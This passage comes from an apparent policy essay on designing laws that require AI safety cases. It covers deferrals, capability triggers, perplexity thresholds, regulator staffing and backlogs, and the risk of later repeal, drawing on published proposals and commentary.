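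Some politicians think this is too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed permanently banning "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under such a ban, a developer could not get a superintelligent system approved, however good its safety case was.

### Is the science ready for stricter proof?

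A regulator cannot sensibly demand proof that nobody knows how to produce, and AI researchers still seem to have much to learn about producing it. Feakins and colleagues think no other safety-critical industry would accept a safety case that relied only on tests at release.

They also note that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. That record gives little reason to expect safety cases to work for AI unless the researchers also adopt those fields' methods. A law that required safety cases in their present form would have the same problem.

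There is no agreement even on how to treat counter-evidence. One influential proposal was for assessors to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally a replacement for safety cases rather than a supplement. OpenAI's dissent reports serve much the same purpose as a risk case, so this disagreement already has practical consequences.

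Feakins and colleagues also discuss Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That seems right in principle, though a developer that has already decided to release a model may still collect mainly evidence that supports releasing it.

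The main reply to the objection about immature science is that early cases show where the gaps are. For example, Feakins and colleagues could criticize a claim about cyberattacks for lacking an argument because other researchers had published the safety case containing it. Offshore operators also learned by writing safety cases, and Shell found costly work to do on its platforms while preparing its own.

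Engineers already understood a good deal about how oil platforms fail, but an AI developer may find a gap in its safety case and not know how to fill it before the next deadline. Early cases are therefore useful mainly if assessors can read them critically and nobody treats acceptance as proof that the model is safe.

The objection also applies to only some parts of the requirement. Without any scientific advance, a legislature can give assessors access to logs and staff, stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors, and make developers respond to a dissent report. It can also require safety cases to cover how the company is run. Feakins and colleagues suggest that careful management matters more when a model is more capable and opaque, although some researchers imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable models.

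The type of evidence required depends on research more than the other elements do. The power to refuse a case depends partly on research, because an assessor can already reject a case that the developer's own logs contradict but has no agreed standard for rejecting one that is merely unconvincing.

### Why a calendar alone fits AI badly

Legislators who schedule requirements in advance have to guess what they will be regulating on each date. The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI law in July 2026, about 18 months before its audit duty starts in January 2028. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time (4.5 doublings). If the best model could complete a 16-hour task when the law was signed, the best model in January 2028 could complete tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

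This is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the doubling time. METR measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes on half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later gave figures close to four months, though the institute's figure is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Over 18 months, task length would grow about 70-fold with a doubling time of 89 days, and about sixfold with one of seven months.

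More recent measurements do not show which figure is right. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Companies may also slow down. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January 2027 at the earliest. And the danger a model poses doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to how long it can work, since some attacks need only a short piece of expert work and others need access that no amount of work will provide.

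Still, even sixfold growth would probably make a list of tests from 2026 out of date. A calendar could also raise the requirements too late or too early. If progress is fast, a model might become dangerous in 2027 while the law still requires only basic proof. If progress is slow, a developer might have to pay for strict proof in 2030 for a model that hardly needs it.

Linking each step to a model's abilities would avoid this, and people at both Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed it. Under Amodei's plan, a model that reached a given level of ability would have to meet the matching safety standard, whatever the date. Pachocki suggests comparing models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method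 of reading a model's written reasoning.

The Vanguard USA gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large gains in ability at around 0.68 to 0.70. A law could, for instance, require intermediate proof for models below 0.80 and strict proof for those below 0.70.

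However, Pachocki acknowledges that a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer without any fall in perplexity. It could therefore become better at cyberattacks without reaching the next step. A regulator also could not fairly compare companies' perplexity figures, because developers measure perplexity on different data; OpenAI, for example, uses its own internal code.

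## How could an AI safety case law keep its deferrals temporary?

Eight design choices would probably help to keep the deferrals in a safety case law temporary. One is to start a duty on a fixed date or when a model reaches a given level of ability, whichever comes first. Some of the eight worked for railroads or oil platforms, and others appear in recent proposals to Congress, but no bill contains all of them. The schedule, staffing figures and tests below are illustrations, not actual proposals.

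### Relief that each developer has to earn

A deferral is less likely to outlast its reason if it expires by default and the regulator can renew it only by publishing findings that support the renewal. For a safety case, the findings might state which claim the developer cannot yet support, what the developer has tried, and what could go wrong in the meantime. Outside researchers could then check whether the claim is really so hard to support.

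A regulator can renew a deferral by copying last year's findings, so the test for deferral matters a great deal, as it did for methyl bromide and biofuels. The developer should have to show that no known method can support its claim, not just that compliance would be expensive.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, applies the same device to relief from state laws. Its override of state laws on AI development would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). After expiry, developers would again face any state laws that the Act had displaced. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have to ask Congress to renew the override, and other groups could demand something in return, such as keeping the safety case dates.

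Deferrals are also easier to keep temporary if the regulator grants them to named developers rather than to a class. If two of 12 developers cannot yet show that their monitoring works, a deferral for those two leaves the other ten under the full duty, with a reason to object if the regulator is too generous. A deferral for the whole class would excuse all 12, and probably any newcomers.

The risk is favouritism, because an official who can spare one company can also treat another more harshly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, and objects that the government improvised with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework from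 the same month, suggests that a regulator hold all equally capable models to the same standard and that developers get a fast appeal to a court. Both protections would suit decisions on deferrals.

A cap on deferrals limits the delay if the regulator is too lenient. If developers always ask for another six months and the regulator agrees four times out of five, the average delay is 24 months without a cap and 4.8 months with a cap of one deferral.

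A regulator can evade a cap on deferrals by weakening the duty instead of postponing it, as the European Commission did with its trading-risk rules. The cap also applies to developers with good reasons for delay, so the law has to set a consequence that the regulator would be willing to impose. The FRONTIER Act's penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Lori Trahan's office. Six months at that rate would cost about $180 million, which is 11 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that has just reached the bill's top tier, but less than half of one per cent for a company earning $50 billion. Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with global revenue, which seems better. Losing the right to sell one model, while keeping the right to sell those the regulator has already accepted, would be more persuasive still.

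### What developers do while they wait

Interim duties can make a deferral easier to end, as they did for the railroads, and give the regulator some early evidence. California's law works partly in this way. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. Ziosi also expects the state's early choices, such as how detailed a safety framework must be, to shape its approach for years.

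The danger is that a minimal interim duty can become permanent. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones, general framework. He sees no realistic way to make the company publish more under that law.

An interim duty should therefore put part of the final duty into effect. A developer could file a complete safety case, with an unredacted copy for the regulator, before anyone is required to accept it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, considers published disclosure one of the quickest duties to set up because templates already exist. But she thinks a law must also specify what is disclosed, when, and who settles disputes about redactions.

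### Triggers, thresholds and old models

A trigger based on a model's abilities still needs a backstop date in case the trigger is never met. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the federal law blueprint that Khan was reviewing, has a trigger but no backstop date. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluate the most capable models before release. This duty would start only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", so it would never start if Congress never funded that capacity.

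Triggers also depend on definitions that people can argue over for years. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. She adds that there is no agreed way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, which OpenAI wants the government to track. The EU avoided such arguments by choosing fixed dates for its high-risk rules. A backstop date keeps most of that advantage, because a dispute over the trigger can delay the duty only until then.

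Coverage thresholds need a similar correction. California's yearly report on its thresholds, which starts in 2027 according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), does not itself change them, but a formula would. If indexed to inflation of 3 per cent a year, a $500 million revenue threshold would rise to about $670 million in ten years. A threshold for computing power should probably fall, because developers need less and less computing power to get the same capability. If the amount they need halves every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations should fall to about 1.3 × 10^25 after three years.

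The drawback is that the formula may be wrong. If the amount halves only every two years, the right figure after three years is about 3.5 × 10^25, and the formula's lower figure would cover companies whose models pose little danger. The law could let the regulator correct the formula in either direction, within limits and with published reasons. It could also give developers at least 180 days' notice of each change, as the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act does for increases.

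Any deferral for models already on sale needs an end date too, or developers will rush to release models before the law applies. Customers who have built products on an old model will then have to move to another. An end date doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Khan notes that the developer cannot observe what happens to a model after that, and it cannot recall the copies either. For these models, the regulator would have to accept the safety case before release, with no transition period.

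### When the assessor is late

A regulator that has to judge safety cases may not finish on time. OpenAI's blueprint would set a statutory time limit for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI missed the deadline because of staff or hardware shortages, or for other reasons, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

Khan objects that such a rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". If CAISI can evaluate 18 models a year on time and developers produce 36, half the models reach the public without a finished evaluation. Developers are the group best placed to lobby for more evaluators, but the shortage gives them little reason to do so.

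OpenAI's rule does stop an agency from blocking a model by ignoring it. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. Under the blueprint, CAISI could not block a release anyway. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes a comment that it is unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous. A missed deadline would therefore deprive the public of some information but not of a veto. The same rule would do more harm in a safety case law, because a case that nobody had finished reading would count as accepted.

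The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government's reviews, so they could do little to reduce a backlog.

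Khan proposes either funding that keeps up with the number of evaluations or a time-limited extension in place of automatic release. The extension is a better default, but it leaves open what happens when it too runs out. One answer would be a single extension of 60 days, after which the developer could offer the model only to a small group of vetted customers until the regulator decided. The regulator would have to publish the reason for the delay and refund the developer's fee. The clock would stop whenever the developer owed the regulator an answer, so the developer wouldn't gain by replying slowly.

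This rule would sometimes be unfair. A developer with a safe model could lose months of revenue because the regulator had hired too few reviewers, and a hostile regulator could use delay as a partial veto. A court could order the regulator to decide, but it could not provide the staff to review the case.

Some proposals avoid the problem by making the government prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress under which the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). Government delays would then never hold up a release. But such a law gives up the main feature of a safety case mandate, the requirement that the developer show its model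 is safe.

### A schedule with one deferral

Suppose a law takes effect on 1 January 2028 and covers 12 developers. Its dates apply to both new models and those already on sale.

| Month | Date | What each model needs | If the developer misses the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 July 2028 | A complete safety case, filed with the regulator | No new releases until it files |
| 12 | 1 January 2029 | A published independent review, and the developer's reply | No new releases, and a fine based on revenue |
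| 24 | 1 January 2030 | The regulator's acceptance | The developer withdraws the model, unless it has a deferral |
| 30 | 1 July 2030 | Acceptance, for a developer with a deferral | The developer withdraws the model |

A developer can get the six-month deferral only if it met the first two dates and the regulator publishes a finding about what evidence is missing. Until the regulator accepts the case, the developer can keep selling the model but cannot release a more capable one. The regulator can grant each developer only one deferral. If a model reaches a listed capability before month 24, the acceptance duty starts for that model immediately.

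The early steps are not especially demanding. Anthropic's framework would have developers engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, even though Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of evaluators does not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would allow a year for the first audit. The longest gap in the schedule, between review and acceptance, is mainly to give the regulator time to hire. Bullock argues that a government cannot build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months.

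### How many reviewers would the regulator need?

Suppose each of the 12 developers makes three major releases a year, and each safety case takes the regulator 1,500 hours to review. The reviews would then take 54,000 hours a year. If a full-time reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on cases, the regulator needs 36 reviewers.

With 18 reviewers, the backlog grows by 18 cases a year.

| | 36 reviewers | 18 reviewers |
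|---|---|---|
| Cases finished each year | 36 | 18 |
| Backlog after one year | 0 | 18 |
| Backlog after two years | 0 | 36 |
| Wait for a case filed after two years | None | Two years |

By then a model might be obsolete before the regulator looked at its case. The regulator could instead keep up by spending 750 hours on each case, but the reviewers would probably skip the slow work, such as interviewing staff and repeating the developer's tests.

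Even 36 reviewers is a minimum, because that figure assumes that cases arrive at regular intervals. If all 12 developers filed cases in the same month, perhaps to match a rival's release, 36 reviewers would need four months to clear them. The figure also depends on how many companies the law covers. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, which would need only 15 reviewers at the same rate.

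The proposed funding could cover reviewers' salaries. If each reviewer cost $600,000 a year including overheads, 36 would cost $21.6 million, and Bullock reports that the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the harder problems at that level of funding are competing with AI companies for a small number of experts and paying for classified computing facilities. OpenAI's blueprint suggests special hiring powers, but she points out that these speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. Many recruits would come from the companies they would review, so the law would need rules on conflicts of interest.

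Private assessors could do some of the assessments. Bullock expects the Illinois audits to cause a race to the bottom, because developers pay their auditors and will prefer lenient ones. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate, so that the number of auditors can grow quickly without lowering quality.

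Khan questions whether a private system is necessary. Governments usually license outside assessors when there are too many assessments to do themselves, but about five laboratories are few enough for a government to handle. Government reviewers might be quicker to organise and would not depend on the developers' money. Government review is probably the better arrangement for a decision that can take a model off the market. Private assessors could still write the independent reviews due at month 12, though they would be hiring from the same small pool of experts as the government.

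### Testing the schedule

Suppose the regulator has only 18 reviewers. Between months 6 and 24, developers would file 54 cases, not counting models released before month 6, and the reviewers would finish 27. Even if everyone got a six-month deferral and no new cases arrived during it, 18 cases would still be waiting at month 30. The rule for late assessors should therefore cover these cases, so that developers do not use up their only deferral because the regulator has too few reviewers. The regulator could also ask each developer to choose two models for review first. The reviewers could finish those 24 cases by month 24, and the developers would withdraw some older models or sell them only to vetted customers.

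A small developer that crossed the threshold in month 20 would have almost no chance of getting its case accepted by month 24. If it got its own 24-month schedule, though, it could sell a powerful model without an accepted case until month 44, and larger companies might train models through new subsidiaries to get the same treatment. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this by counting a company's affiliates together. A reasonable compromise would be to give the newcomer 90 days to file, six months to get an independent review and a year to get acceptance, so its acceptance deadline would be month 32. It would still have an advantage over its rivals for eight months, but the capability trigger would apply to it throughout.

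The trigger matters most if capability jumps before month 24. Suppose that in month 15 a model proves able to break into well-defended networks without help. The calendar alone would not require acceptance of the developer's safety case for another nine months. With the trigger, the developer has to wait for acceptance before releasing the model, and six reviewers could assess the case in two months.

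This would take a third of an 18-person staff. If three rivals reached the same level that quarter, the four cases would take nearly 90 per cent of the staff's time, and other reviews would almost stop. The developer might also avoid running tests that could set off the trigger, so the law should let the independent reviewer's results and serious incidents outside the laboratory count towards it too.

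A change of legislature is harder to plan for. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it before the new one meets in January. A law that took effect in January 2028 would face a similar change a year later, when the Congress elected in November 2028 took its seats. By then, developers would have filed their safety cases and paid for independent reviews, but the law would not yet require the cases to be accepted. Congress could remove that requirement before anyone had met it, as it removed the attestation requirement for small American companies.

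The regulator could reduce this risk by accepting or rejecting a few volunteered cases in the first year, so that the new Congress could see what the duty achieved. Congress could also weaken the law without repealing it, by cutting the budget from 36 reviewers to 18. Paying for reviewers from a levy on developers would help. A levy that covered the whole staff would average $1.8 million a year for each of the 12 companies. The regulator would then depend on money from the companies it judged, but the law would set the amount and the companies could not switch to another regulator.

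### Four objections

Hard dates could produce compliance only on paper, because a developer that is short of time may write whatever the law accepts. The schedule reduces this risk by giving the regulator 18 months to reject a bad case after the developer files it. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could become a checkbox exercise. They would let auditors choose their own measures of safety instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and would protect the auditors' measures against gaming.

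The regulator also has to be able to act on what reviewers find. Bullock complains that under the Great American AI Act a developer might satisfy the law by hiring an auditor and handing over its records, without having to act meaningfully on the auditor's recommendations. But a regulator facing a fixed date may still accept weak cases on the promise of later work, as Britain's offshore regulator did.

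Another objection is that safety cases cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. At $600,000 a case, three reviews a year would take 3 per cent of revenue from a company earning $60 million, but less than 0.01 per cent from one earning $50 billion. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier tier, and says their effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

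A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's models fell below California's computing threshold, although government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A levy in proportion to revenue would therefore be better than an exemption for small companies. Larger developers would object to subsidising their rivals, and small companies would still have to write their own safety cases at their own expense.

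No law can bind a later legislature, but a law can make repeal the only way to extend a deferral. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and that overriding a president's veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. A bill to repeal the safety case duty would face the same thresholds.

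Those hurdles also make the law hard to pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest in AI safety rules in both parties, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Letting later legislators change the schedule also has some benefit, because they will know more about AI than those who wrote it.

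Some exemptions turn out to be justified, as the audit exemption arguably was for the smallest companies, and some AI developers may deserve one too. The schedule allows for this but requires evidence first. For example, by month 20 the regulator might have reviewed 20 cases from smaller developers, at a cost of $12 million, and found no serious fault that the independent reviewers had missed. Legislators could then sensibly exempt those developers from the acceptance duty and keep the independent review. They should still set a date to review the exemption, because 20 clean cases are compatible with a serious fault in as many as 14 per cent of such cases.
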